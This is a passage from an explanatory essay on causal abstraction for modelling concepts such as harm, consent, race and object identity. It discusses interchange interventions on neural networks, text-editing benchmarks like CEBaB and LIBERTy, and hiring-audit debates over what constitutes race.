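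Splitting a coarse variable gives definite predictions but loses the variable's simplicity. In the example from Spirtes and Scheines, dividing "medium" leaves four values for four combinations of LDL and HDL, so the high-level model is no simpler than the combinations it was meant to summarize. Dong suggests that someone forecasting a country's mortality over several decades may do better with a few coarse variables, such as obesity, than with a long list of habits. In a causal abstraction test, each new variable also needs its own location in the network, and the network may not represent the parts separately.

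Another remedy keeps the coarse value and fixes a probability distribution over the low-level values that realize it. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) develops this approach for cases that violate its abstract invariance condition. The condition allows two low-level values to share a high-level value only if they have the same downstream effects, as measured by the high-level variables.

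Their example has two insurance companies and three plans, here called A, B and C. At company 1, 40% of customers have plan A, 10% have plan B and 50% have plan C. At company 2 the shares are 10%, 40% and 50%. A claim succeeds with probability 0.9 under A or C, but only 0.1 under B. An analyst records plans A and B as "cheap" and plan C as "expensive". She then wants to know how a cheap plan affects the chance of a successful claim. The method works like this:

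1. List the low-level values that "cheap" covers, which are A and B.
2. Weight each by how common it is among cheap plans, given the causes of the plan variable. Here the only cause is the company. At company 1, plan A gets 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8 and plan B gets 0.2. At company 2 the weights are reversed.
3. Interpret "set the plan to cheap" as a random draw with those weights. At company 1 the chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and at company 2 it is 0.26.
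4. Move the result of the draw into the noise of the high-level model, and add an arrow from company to claim. The company now affects the claim even when the plan stays at "cheap", because it affects which cheap plan the customer is likely to have.

Xia and Bareinboim prove that a model built in this way agrees with the low-level model on every question about interventions that can be expressed in the high-level variables, provided the interventions are interpreted as random draws. In one experiment, they reduced pictures of coloured digits to "light" or "dark" and trained networks to estimate a causal effect. The error of the network with the extra arrow fell as it got more data, but the network without the arrow could not learn the right answer.

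The drawback is that the answer depends on the population. If the two companies are equally common, the overall chance of success with a cheap plan is 0.50. If company 1 has 70% of the customers, the chance is about 0.60, although the plans are the same. In the cholesterol table, the method gives a heart disease probability of about 0.61 for a medium total, but any particular way of reaching that total gives 0.8 or 0.1. The method also makes a causal abstraction test less strict. The high-level model would predict only an average over many interchange interventions, with source inputs drawn in the right proportions, so no single intervention could refute it.

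A modeller can also accept that causal consistency holds only approximately and state the error. Beckers and Halpern, together with Frederick Eberhardt, published a theory of approximate causal abstraction in 2019. One natural measure of the error is the largest gap between the two sides of the consistency equation over all permitted interventions:

$$\varepsilon = \max_i \; d\big(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)),\ \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)})\big)$$

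where $d$ measures the distance between two results, such as the difference between two probabilities. For a medium total, the best single prediction by this measure is 0.45, halfway between 0.1 and 0.8, and its error is 0.35. That is too large to be useful. If the two ways of reaching a medium total gave 0.28 and 0.32 instead, a prediction of 0.30 would have an error of only 0.02, and few people would bother to split the variable.

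This keeps the model small, but someone has to decide how much error is acceptable and check every potentially relevant way of realizing the value. An average error would be easier to estimate, but it can hide a rare case in which the model is badly wrong. An interchange intervention accuracy of 0.9 has the same weakness, since the failures might be random or all come from one way of realizing a value.

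The last resort is to drop the variable. Dong recommends being ready to do this when the variable's effect is too ambiguous to manage or when the available interventions cannot reveal it. The remaining model may still be testable, but if the dropped variable was the concept itself, passing the test no longer shows whether the network has that concept.

### Well-being as a candidate variable

Well-being looks like a useful variable for a model of harm, because many people would compare how the patient fares after the operation with how she would have fared without it. If well-being were only the model's final output, the researcher would need a way to read it but not to set it. In a model of harm, however, it would sit between the text and the verdict. On a scale from 0 to 10, the researcher may have to take a value of 4 from the robber's story and set it in the surgeon's, which would raise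 all of Dong's problems.

A well-being score of 4 could describe someone who is in constant pain but can still work, or someone who is paralysed but feels no pain, and only the first is likely to ask for painkillers. People also disagree about what well-being is. Some philosophers identify it with pleasure and the absence of suffering, others with getting what one wants, and others with a list of goods such as health and friendship. A drug that left a father content but unable to look after his children would raise his well-being on the first view and might lower it on the other two. Interventions on the text can also change more than the intended variable. Adding a sentence that says the robber later paid for the victim's treatment raises the victim's well-being, but it may also change the reader's verdict by making the robber look better.

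Well-being needs separate drafts, as consent did, because people disagree about what it is. Fixing a distribution would work badly here because robbery stories and surgery stories probably contain different mixtures of pain and disability. A 4 would then stand for one mixture in the source input and another in the base input, much as "cheap" stands for different things at the two insurance companies.

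Within one draft, the researcher could start with pain and bodily function as separate variables and test whether she can merge them into a single well-being variable. She would collect stories with the same combined score of 4 but different mixtures of the two, and ask people whether the victim was harmed. If 70% said yes when the 4 came from pain and 66% when it came from paralysis, predicting 68% for both would be off by only two percentage points. If the figures were 90% and 40%, she should keep the two variables separate and leave well-being out of the model.

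## Saying which changes count as an intervention on the concept

A researcher who has chosen pain and consent as variables, and given them values, still has to decide what counts as setting one of them. She could give a patient a painkiller, rewrite a sentence of the story, or overwrite some activity inside the network. These are all things a person does, whereas an intervention is a step in a calculation on a causal model. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, call the things people do actions, and argue that a causal model makes no testable prediction about an action until somebody says which intervention it counts as.

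### A prediction that cannot fail

The paper introduces the problem with a dialogue. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, which vary together, and he wants to know which causes the other. Sofia is sure that A causes B. She tells him that if he intervenes to set B to 5, A will keep varying around 0 as before.

Omar does something, but B still varies, so Sofia replies that he hasn't set B to 5. On his second attempt, B is always 5, but A is always 1, and Sofia objects that he has also intervened on A. On his third, B is always 5 and A varies as it used to. Sofia takes this as proof that she was right.

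Her test can't show that B doesn't cause A, because she counts an action as setting B to 5 only if it makes B equal 5 and leaves the distribution of A unchanged. Every action she counts therefore gives the result she predicted, even if B causes A.

Jørgensen and colleagues state the rule in general form. An action $a$ counts as an intervention $d$ exactly when

$$P_a(Z) = P_{M,d}(Z)$$

where $Z$ stands for the model's variables, the left side is the distribution people observe after the action, and the right side is what the model $M$ predicts for the intervention. They call a model valid if its prediction is correct for every action that counts as an intervention. Under this rule, that only requires the prediction to be correct whenever it is correct. Every model that fits the observations made without intervening is therefore valid, and no experiment can refute it.

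Their version of the cholesterol example shows how the rule keeps a bad model from being rejected. LDL and HDL vary independently around 0, on an artificial scale, and the average heart disease score is 2 × LDL − HDL. A model with only total cholesterol fits the observations best if it predicts a score of half the total. If someone raises the average LDL by 1, the total also rises by 1, so the model predicts an average score of 0.5, but the observed average is 2.

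A defender of the model can answer this apparent refutation by saying that the action changed the relation between cholesterol and heart disease, so it wasn't an intervention on total cholesterol alone. The defender would accept an action that raises LDL and HDL by 0.5 each, because it gives the predicted 0.5.

### Requirements that cannot all hold

Perhaps a better rule exists. Jørgensen and colleagues list five conditions that seem reasonable for any rule connecting actions to interventions. They treat one of them, D0, as non-negotiable: an action that counts as setting B to 5 must actually leave B at 5. The others are:

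- **D1.** If an action has exactly the effects that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- **D2.** An action doesn't count as two interventions with different predicted effects.
- **D3.** Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the modeller has listed.
- **D4.** An action doesn't count as an intervention if it creates a dependence between variables that the model's arrows rule out.

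They prove that any rule satisfying D1 to D4 is the circular rule, at least for actions that change the distribution of the variables. Suppose an action counts as intervention d. By D4, its results are consistent with the model's arrows, so we can construct an intervention b, perhaps on many variables at once, that reproduces those results. If we add b to the list, the action counts as b by D1 and still counts as d by D3. By D2, b and d must then predict the same results, so the prediction for d was correct. The argument works for any action and any d, so no prediction can be wrong.

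Anyone who wants a testable model therefore has to give up at least one requirement. Jørgensen and colleagues work out several ways to do this, each with a cost:

| Given up | Which actions count | Price |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | Only those that make the variables they set independent of their usual causes | An action that does this to one variable, but only alters another's dependence on its causes, can refute an otherwise good model |
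| D2 | Those that give the variable the right value by changing how it comes about, whatever else they do | An action that changes two variables at once can refute an otherwise good model |
| D3 | Those that pass the circular rule, with a fixed ranking of interventions to settle other cases | The rule is artificial, and its inventors don't expect it to be useful |
| D4 | Those that pass the circular rule, except that they may create new dependences | A model with an arrow between every two variables still cannot fail |
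| D1 and D2 | Only the simplest of the actions that count when D2 alone is given up | Somebody has to supply a measure of simplicity from outside the model |

If Sofia gave up D2, Omar's second attempt would count as setting B to 5. Her model would then fail because A was always 1, even if A causes B.

The rule about the simplest action seems closest to ordinary practice. Suppose researchers pay inactive people to smoke a pack of cigarettes over a week, then measure their heart health. If the participants also start exercising to make up for the smoking, the study no longer measures the effect of smoking. One possible reason is that smoking and exercising is a more complicated change than smoking alone.

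But people can measure simplicity in different ways. In another example from Jørgensen and colleagues, a person chooses among six positions, three of them on the left. Two of those three win a reward, and a model says that going left wins with probability 2/3. If the simplest way to go left is to pick one of the three positions at random, the model is correct. If it is to walk as few steps as possible, the person always goes to the nearest position, which loses, and the model is wrong. It would be hard to find a measure of simplicity that most people would accept for ranking all the ways of taking away a patient's consent.

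### Where neural networks escape the problem

Jørgensen and colleagues argue in an appendix that causal abstraction's map $\omega$ doesn't settle which actions count as high-level interventions. The map takes each low-level intervention to a high-level one, so an action would count as a particular high-level intervention if it counted as one of the low-level interventions that $\omega$ maps to that high-level one. But someone still has to say which actions count as the low-level interventions, and doing that in the same way would take a still more detailed model, and so on without end.

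Jørgensen and colleagues accept that the regress stops with neural networks. A network is built as a causal model, so its wiring is known, and nobody disputes that an experimenter who overwrites a unit has set that unit. Even the circular rule is harmless at this level, because there is independent reason to regard the network's own wiring as the correct model. They consider this an exception, and think that in most applications no level is free of ambiguity.

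The appendix also shows that a correct abstraction can mislead when it is used for interventions outside its list. Suppose a variable takes the values 1 to 4 with equal probability, and a high-level model represents it as two binary digits, each an independent coin toss. This is a correct abstraction by the definition Beckers and Halpern use, since setting the variable to any value corresponds to setting both digits. Setting it to 1, for example, sets both digits to 0. But if someone counts this as setting only the second digit to 0, the model wrongly predicts that the first is still a coin toss. Similarly, a researcher who has tested only joint changes to consent and injury should be careful when making claims about consent alone.

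The exception for neural networks covers their units, but a concept like consent is at a higher level, so the experimenter still needs an alignment map to specify which pattern of activity counts as "no consent". The usual way of finding one is uncomfortably close to Sofia's rule. Pîslar and colleagues, for example, selected their slice of GPT-2's activity by training it so that the network's outputs after an exchange matched the high-level model's. The test stayed informative because they could select only a slice of a given size within one layer, and the same slice had to work for many pairs of inputs.

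### Borrowing the value from another input

As Pîslar and colleagues note, the general theory of causal abstraction leaves open which interventions to test. Interchange interventions settle this by taking values from other inputs. This also rules out Sofia's excuse, because the high-level model assigns "no consent" to the robber's story before the exchange, so the experimenter cannot claim after seeing the output that she had set a different value.

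The value need not belong to particular units. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be a layer's activity on the base and source inputs, and let $R$ be a matrix that reads off the quantities thought to hold the variable. The exchange replaces the base activity with

$$h = h_b + R^{\top}(R h_s - R h_b)$$

which changes those quantities and leaves everything at right angles to them alone. Suppose a layer has two units, with consent represented by their sum and something else by their difference. The units are at 3 and 1 on the surgeon's story, and at 2 and 8 on the robber's. The exchange raises the sum from 4 to 10 but keeps the difference at 2, so the units end up at 6 and 4. Neither unit has a value that it took on either story.

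This definition of an intervention is exact, but it lets the experimenter set consent only to values that occur in her stories. The exchange may also put the network into a state that no text would produce, and its behaviour in that state may tell us little about how it normally works.

### Editing one aspect of a text

Another way to define the intervention is to ask people to make it by editing the text. In *CEBaB*, the best-known early benchmark of this kind, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking website OpenTable. Each worker had a goal, such as making the review negative about the food, and had to keep everything else the same. A review could be positive or negative about each of four aspects (food, service, ambiance and noise), or not mention it. The original and edited reviews together came to 15,089 texts.

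Five crowdworkers then labelled every text for each aspect, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority label for the aspect matched the goal. Abraham and colleagues compared pairs of texts that came from the same original and differed in their label for only one aspect. They could then measure how much a change in that aspect moved people's ratings, and how much it moved the predictions of a BERT model trained to rate reviews:

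| Aspect changed from negative to positive | Change in people's rating | Change in BERT's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 stars | +1.90 stars |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

This procedure avoids the circularity in Sofia's rule. Whether an edit counts as an intervention on food depends on how readers label the four aspects, not on the overall rating, so a model that predicts the overall rating can turn out to be wrong.

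The benchmark tests explanation methods, which estimate how much a concept influences a network's output. Most did worse than a simple baseline that replaced the edited review with an unrelated real review that had the same predicted labels.

The instruction to "keep everything else the same" is hard to satisfy, though, and the labels show only whether the other three aspects stayed the same. Many of the edits rewrote a large part of the review, so they may also have changed its tone or how honest the reviewer seemed. In a story about harm, changes like these might be exactly what affects a reader's verdict.

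### Letting the change spread

An editor who changes one fact and holds everything else fixed also removes the consequences of that change. Suppose she rewrites the surgeon's story so that the patient refuses consent. If she changes nothing else, the surgeon operates against the patient's will. If she lets the change have its likely effects, the surgeon doesn't operate. Both versions remove consent, but people would probably judge them very differently.

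*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) makes the second kind of change systematically. It uses a structural causal model of the concepts in a text, and GPT-4o then writes text expressing the concepts' values. Its three collections cover interviews with nurses about workplace violence, posts about medical symptoms, and personal statements by job applicants. Each causal model has at least eight concepts. In the job applicant model, gender affects candidate quality only through other variables, such as education and work experience.

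To produce a changed text, they follow three steps:

1. Keep the noise values from the original text. These include an invented author and a template for the structure of the text, so that both versions tell the same story.
2. Set the chosen concept to its new value.
3. Recompute every concept that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again with its random choices switched off.

The resulting test sets each contain between 932 and 1,317 pairs, with texts averaging more than 300 words. Toker and colleagues criticize human edits because such edits only approximate the effects of a real change in the process that produces the texts. They acknowledge that their own causal models are not meant to mirror the real world. Their changed texts are correct for an artificial process that includes GPT-4o.

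The choice between the two definitions affects which explanation method does better. One method has a language model rewrite the text to have the new value, and another matches the text to a similar existing one that already has it. Gat and colleagues found that rewriting did better on the restaurant reviews. On the new benchmark, the best version of the matching method had an average error of 0.34, compared with 0.55 for rewriting. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models have an advantage when human edits are the standard because they are good at imitating those edits.

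### Changing the fact or changing what the network represents

"Set the headache to absent" may mean a change in the world, such as a painkiller taking the headache away, or a change in what the network represents, so that it treats the patient as somebody without a headache. The two meanings can require opposite predictions from the same causal model.

Suppose that half the patients at a clinic have flu and the other half have a cold. Flu causes a headache in 80% of cases, and a cold causes one in 20%. A patient with a headache has flu with probability 0.8. If a painkiller removes the headache, the probability is still 0.8, because the headache does not affect the illness. But a patient who never had a headache has flu with probability 0.2.

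A researcher writes down the model "illness causes headache" and tests whether a network that diagnoses patients from their descriptions has learned it. The base input describes a patient with a headache, and the source input describes one without. She swaps in the activity for "no headache" and predicts that the diagnosis of flu will stay at 0.8, since headaches don't cause flu. It drops to 0.2, and she concludes that the network hasn't learned the model. But she has tested a model of the world as if it were a model of the network's reasoning. A network that has learned the model should answer 0.2 once it represents the patient as having no headache.

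The medical posts in the benchmark by Toker and colleagues have the same structure. The disease causes the symptoms, so changing a symptom in the causal model does not change the disease. Yet all five language models they tested changed their predictions when the headache changed. For DeBERTa, one of the models trained on these posts, the absolute changes in the disease probabilities added up to 0.398 on average, so about 20 percentage points of probability moved from some diseases to others. It would be a mistake to count this shift as an error, and Toker and colleagues give no true effect for comparison in this collection.

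The researcher could repair her test by writing a model of the diagnosis, with an arrow from the reported headache to the verdict. If she wants to know whether the network has learned the direction of causation, she can describe the action in the text. In one version, the patient never had a headache, and in the other, the patient had one until taking a painkiller. If painkillers work equally well for both illnesses, the answers should be about 0.2 and 0.8, respectively.

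For the concept of harm, an interchange intervention on consent changes only what the network represents. The high-level model should therefore predict the verdict people would give if they read that the patient had refused but the operation went ahead. The model's consent variable stands for consent as a reader understands it from the story, which leaves open whether the network also represents the facts when a human reader would be mistaken about them.

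## Keeping what defines a concept apart from what it causes

A draft model of harm might contain the variables "broken arm" and "injury", with an arrow from the first to the second. But the broken arm is the injury, not a cause of it like a fall or a blow, so a doctor couldn't heal one without healing the other. The arrow looks natural since most people would say that the victim has an injury because he has a broken arm.

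A relation is constitutive if some facts make up or define another fact rather than cause it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, distinguish constitutive from causal relations by time. A window breaks a moment after somebody throws a rock at it, whereas atoms make up a water molecule at every moment it exists. August is part of summer in the northern hemisphere by definition, so it doesn't cause summer.

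People confuse the two relations because both can answer a "why" question. One answer to why John is Catholic is that his parents raised him in the Church, which is a cause. Another is that he goes to Mass and holds the Church's beliefs, which is part of what it is to be Catholic. One event can also stand in both relations. A man's death makes his wife a widow at once, wherever she is, and it may cause her grief for years.

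Constitutive relations violate modularity, the requirement that a researcher can change each variable in a causal model without directly changing the others. Suppose a model has one variable for an object's colour and another for its shade. Changing an object from red to blue necessarily changes its shade, for example from crimson to cyan. If a researcher draws an arrow from colour to shade, the model represents the new shade as an effect of the new colour, even though they are the same change. The model also lets her set the colour to blue and the shade to crimson, a combination no object can have.

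In an ordinary causal model, someone could set LDL cholesterol to 120, HDL to 70 and total cholesterol to 180, even though the LDL and HDL values add up to 190. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) lists other quantities that cause the same problem, such as weight in pounds and weight in kilograms, or the motion of a gas's molecules and its temperature.

### Separate models for shade and colour

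In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) explain a repair with an example philosophers often use. A trainer has taught a bird to peck at objects of any shade of red. When the bird pecks at a crimson object, it seems true both that it pecks because the object is crimson and that it pecks because the object is red.

The repair puts the two statements in separate models, so that shade affects pecking in the low-level model and colour affects pecking in the high-level model. An alignment map takes crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. If someone repaints a crimson object cyan, the bird stops pecking. Setting the colour from red to blue in the high-level model gives the same result, so the map is causally consistent.

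The map would not be consistent for every bird. Compare a second bird that pecks only at scarlet:

| Shade | Colour it maps to | First bird | Second bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimson | Red | Pecks | Doesn't peck |
| Scarlet | Red | Pecks | Pecks |
| Cyan | Blue | Doesn't peck | Doesn't peck |
| Turquoise | Blue | Doesn't peck | Doesn't peck |

For the second bird, "set the colour to red" is ambiguous in the same way as "set total cholesterol to 200". Red has the same definition for both birds, so a correct definition doesn't guarantee a consistent map.

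Changing an object's colour still changes its shade, but this no longer violates modularity, because modularity applies only within a single model. Neither model contains both colour and shade, so nobody can set them to contradictory values.

Beckers and colleagues offer another repair that keeps both variables in one model and adds constraints on which values can occur together. In one of their examples, a model contains the temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, with the constraint F = 1.8C + 32, and a patient gets heatstroke at 40 °C or above. An outside factor fixes the temperature at 35 °C, which is 95 °F. Someone who sets the Fahrenheit variable to 104 must also disconnect the Celsius variable from its function, so that only the constraint determines it. Otherwise the Celsius variable stays fixed at 35 and the model has no solution. Once disconnected, the Celsius variable becomes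 40, and the patient gets heatstroke.

A modeller who disconnects variables must state how she carries out a change. If she raises total cholesterol and disconnects only LDL, LDL rises by the whole amount. If she disconnects every kind of cholesterol, the model has many solutions, one for each way of reaching the new total. Beckers and colleagues also show that a constraint can replace an alignment map by allowing only the pairs of low-level and high-level states that the map connects. For a causal abstraction test, using separate models is the simpler repair, because the test needs two models anyway.

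### Race in hiring audits

Nearly everyone agrees that crimson is a shade of red, but people disagree about what makes up a person's race. The question matters for audit studies, in which researchers send employers applications that differ in only one respect. In the best-known one, published in 2004 as *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés, each randomly given a white-sounding or a Black-sounding name. Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, so the first rate was 50% higher.

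Because the names were assigned at random, differences in education or experience cannot explain the gap. But Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects the model of discrimination behind the conclusion that the applicants' race caused it. In that model, researchers measure a "treatment effect of race" by changing the race of people who are otherwise identical.

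Hu and Kohler-Hausmann develop the objection using sex and religion. In the 1970s the University of California, Berkeley accepted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35% of the women. The gap arose because women applied more often to the more competitive departments, and it disappeared within departments. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal models, draws arrows from sex to admission and from sex to choice of department. An analyst can then find the direct effect of sex on admission by holding the department fixed and changing only the sex.

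Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that this treats sex as a trait that would stay the same, and influence admissions in the same way, even if men and women chose the same departments. They hold the social constructionist view that social practices and beliefs constitute categories such as race and sex. On this view, people's association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society, not a separate effect of it.

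Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the problem is easier to see with religion. Sunday Mass and the authority of the Pope are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. Suppose a causal model contains the variables "Catholic" and "Sunday Mass", and someone intervenes so that all Catholics attend a synagogue on Saturdays instead. Modularity implies that being Catholic would otherwise stay the same and keep its other effects. They think this is wrong, because the category itself would have changed. They accept that an individual can stop going to Mass and still be Catholic.

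Their argument also concerns what makes discrimination wrong. Suppose an admissions officer rejects applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is unkind and irrational, but it isn't wrong in the way sex discrimination is, because attached earlobes have no wider social meaning. It would be more like sex discrimination if society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics. A model that isolates sex from such social patterns therefore leaves out what makes sex discrimination distinctively wrong.

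### From a résumé to the effect of race

Another draft of *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, which uses gender as its main example, breaks the modularity argument into three premises. First, discrimination requires that a person's gender or race cause their worse treatment. Second, causal models require modularity. Third, a model of an audit has to include race or gender together with features that partly constitute it, such as names. It seems to follow that causal models cannot express claims about discrimination.

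Mossé and colleagues reply that this follows only if all the variables have to be in a single model, and they use three models instead:

- The low-level model contains all of an applicant's attributes, such as name, education, work history and dress, and how they affect callbacks.
- One high-level model has an arrow from race to callback. A theory of what constitutes race supplies the map from the attributes to a race.
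- Another high-level model has an arrow from résumé to callback. Its map keeps the attributes on the résumé and drops the others.

Race and its constituents are never in the same model. The two maps then connect the effect of race with what an audit measures:

$$P(\text{callback} \mid do(\text{Race}_1)) - P(\text{callback} \mid do(\text{Race}_2))$$
$$= P(\text{callback} \mid do(\text{Résumé}_1)) - P(\text{callback} \mid do(\text{Résumé}_2))$$

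Here "do" marks an intervention, and the two résumés differ only in the name. Race₁ is the most common race among the people who could have sent the first résumé, and Race₂ is the most common among those who could have sent the second. If the résumé map is causally consistent, changing the résumé has the same effect as replacing a person from the first group with one from the second. If the race map is also causally consistent, this replacement has the same effect as changing race. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, the right side is 9.65 − 6.45 = 3.2 percentage points, so the effect of race would also be 3.2 points.

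The assumption about the résumé map is modest, because the employer sees only the résumé. The race map requires the much stronger assumption that every change of attributes that counts as a change of race has the same effect on callbacks, just as every change from a red shade to a blue one has the same effect on the first bird. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether changing only the name meets this condition.

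Even if it does, the two résumés may describe groups that aren't useful to compare. An engineering résumé with the name Andrew might fit many men called Andrew, while the same résumé with the name Anne might fit only a small and unusual group of women. Mossé and colleagues think the comparison can still matter, for instance to an auditor who believes that female engineers should have the same opportunities as male ones. The auditor's belief is a moral judgement that doesn't come from the equation.

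### Different maps, different verdicts

A made-up employer shows how much depends on the theory of race. This employer ignores names, but calls back 10% of applicants from Harvard and 6% of equally qualified applicants from Howard, a historically Black university. Suppose that changing any feature on a résumé that counts as part of race is enough to change the race to which the résumé maps. Three theories then give three results:

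| What makes up race | Effect of race on this employer's callbacks |
|---|---|
| Ancestry only | Unknown, because changing a résumé doesn't change anybody's ancestry |
| Ancestry and names | 0 points |
| Ancestry, names and schooling | 0 points by changing the name, 4 by changing the university |

On the last theory the map isn't causally consistent, and someone has to choose how to combine the two effects. Their average is 2 points, their maximum is 4, and their geometric mean (the square root of 0 × 4) is 0. Mossé and colleagues point out that this choice is partly moral. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw argued in 1989 that Black women's experiences of discrimination differ from those of women in general, and an average over all women can hide that difference.

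Courts face similar choices. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court considered an employer that had fired a gay man for his sexual orientation. The majority found this was sex discrimination, because the employer would not have fired a woman attracted to men. The dissenting judges compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired.

The dissenters' comparison fits a map on which sexual orientation isn't part of gender, so orientation stays fixed when gender changes. Mossé and colleagues contrast this with a map on which gender has four values: men and women who conform to gender norms, and men and women who don't. On that map, a man attracted to men has the value "gender-nonconforming man". Changing his orientation would change his gender value and would have saved his job, so on this map gender made a difference to whether he lost it.

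Both sides can use the framework of Mossé and colleagues to state exactly where they disagree, but it doesn't determine which map is right. Mossé and colleagues suggest that causal consistency can count in a map's favour. For example, if employers treat conforming and nonconforming men very differently, a map that puts both under "man" will predict badly. But consistency can't be the only guide, because a map that defined race as whatever employers respond to would predict callbacks perfectly without being a map of race.

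The reply also does not address part of Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection. They distinguish what makes a person Catholic from what makes Catholicism the religion it is, and the map from attributes to race covers only the first kind of question. It works for changing the name on one résumé while social practices stay the same. If names lost their association with race throughout society, the map itself would change. One could add social practices to the low-level model, but one would then have to specify how race depends on them.

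Other defenders of causal models avoid putting race itself in the model. In 2011 James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed studying the effects of perceived race instead. Mossé and colleagues reply that the same problem arises there, because an employer's perception of race isn't separate from how he perceives names and education. Naftali Weinberger argued in 2022 that names are signals of gender and don't constitute it. Mossé and colleagues worry that nothing is left to constitute gender if names, dress, education and everything else an auditor varies or holds fixed are only signals.

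### Changing one constituent at a time

Another way to avoid the problem is to study a concept's constituents separately. In 2016 Maya Sen and Omar Wasow described race as a "bundle of sticks" and suggested that researchers change one stick, such as a feature of a person's neighbourhood, and measure its effect within one racial group. A model of that effect doesn't need a variable for race as a whole.

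Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality*, build a method on a similar idea. They treat a social category only as a way of dividing people into groups, and allow at most one of its defining features into the causal model. Researchers then estimate how practical interventions affect each group. In one example, a hiring committee wants to reduce a gender gap in job applications by running booths at career fairs. Suppose that 20% of the men and 10% of the women it hopes to attract apply. A booth at one fair would raise these rates to 21% and 17%, and a booth at another to 26% and 12%. The first would reduce the gap from 10 points to 4 and the second would widen it to 14, so the committee can choose the first without knowing what gender itself causes.

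This works well for reducing inequality, but less well for finding a concept inside a neural network. If race is only a label for sorting people into groups, the high-level model has no variable for it, so researchers have nothing to exchange between two inputs. They could learn that a network represents names and universities separately without learning whether it combines them into a representation of race.

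### Sorting the features of a concept

The repair that Mossé and colleagues propose suggests a procedure for writing down other concepts:

1. List the features that people mention when they explain the concept or apply it to cases.
2. Ask of each feature whether changing it would itself be a change in the concept, or would only lead to one or follow from one.
3. Put the defining features in a low-level model, and write a map from them to the values of the concept.
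4. Put the concept in the high-level model, with arrows from its causes and to its effects, and leave its defining features out of that model.
5. If people disagree about whether a feature defines the concept, record the disagreement and write a separate map for each view.
6. Change the concept in each way that a map allows, and check whether the effects are the same. Decide in advance how to combine them if they differ.

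For a patient's consent to an operation, the sorting might look like this:

| Feature | Relation to consent | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| She says yes, knowing the risks | Defines it | The map |
| A friend recommended the operation | Causes it | An arrow to consent |
| The surgeon operates | Is an effect of it | An arrow from consent |
| She was afraid to refuse her doctor | Disputed | Two versions of the map |

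People may agree on all the facts and still disagree about the last feature, fear. Some think fear cancels consent, so the map has to include it. Others think fear is only what led her to consent, so it belongs with the friend's recommendation. A researcher who wrote only one version would build one side's answer into the test without noticing. The same can happen with "person", since people disagree about whether memory or the body makes somebody the same person over time.

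An experiment can hold a feature fixed even when the map includes it. Mossé and colleagues imagine an auditor who sends a man and a woman, both wearing skirts, to job interviews to find out how employers treat men who defy gender norms. In a single model, holding dress fixed as a separate variable would imply that it isn't part of gender, but her study depends on it being part of gender. With separate models, she can include dress in the map and still keep it the same for both applicants.

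The adding network from the earlier example is consistent with the procedure, even though S = a + b is true by definition and the high-level model has arrows from a and b to S. In that model, S stands for a stage in the network's calculation. The network computes it from the digits, and an experimenter can set it to 9 while the digits remain 1 and 2. Similarly, a network might represent "crimson" in one layer and compute "red" from it in a later one. An experimenter could then make the network treat the object as blue without changing its representation of the shade, though nobody could make the object itself blue while keeping it crimson.

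The same relation can therefore belong in a map when the model describes the world and in an arrow when it describes a network's reasoning. If a researcher thinks that a network first represents a patient's answer and fear, and then works out whether the patient consented, the researcher can draw arrows from the answer and the fear to consent, and use the map as the function that computes consent. Interchange interventions can then test whether the network takes those steps. Without such a hypothesis, the researcher can use two maps in a row, one from the network's activity to the defining features and another from those features to consent. If both maps are causally consistent and their permitted interventions match, the combined map is also causally consistent.

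## Writing a model of object identity

The map for consent assumes that the patient who said yes is the patient on the operating table. If a hospital mixes up two patients, the operation can lack consent even when every feature in the map is present. So a model of harm needs to represent that something at one time is the same thing as something at another. Ordinary objects are the easiest case to start with.

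Object identity is hard to represent in a structural causal model because the modeller fixes the list of variables in advance. Suppose a researcher models two identical coins on a table with one variable for the position of coin 1 and another for the position of coin 2. The model then assumes that coin 1 at noon is the same object as coin 1 at one o'clock, so it can't be used to ask whether they are the same. A fixed list of variables also makes it hard to model objects that begin, end, split or merge. When an iceberg breaks in two, for example, the model still has only one variable for the two pieces.

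She must also decide what kind of thing she is tracking. *Infants' metaphysics*, a paper on how babies tell objects apart, gives the example of asking how many there are in a pack of cards. The answer could be 52 cards, four suits or billions of molecules. Sameness also depends on the kind. A butterfly is the same animal as the caterpillar it came from but not the same caterpillar.

### Choosing the closest continuer

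In *Tracing the Identity of Objects* (2006), Lance Rips, Sergey Blok and George Newman proposed an account of how people judge whether a later object is the same one as an earlier object. They adapted it from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a later thing can be the original only if it is the original's closest continuer. *Putting your money where your self is* sets out Nozick's rule as a decision tree and notes that being closest is not sufficient.

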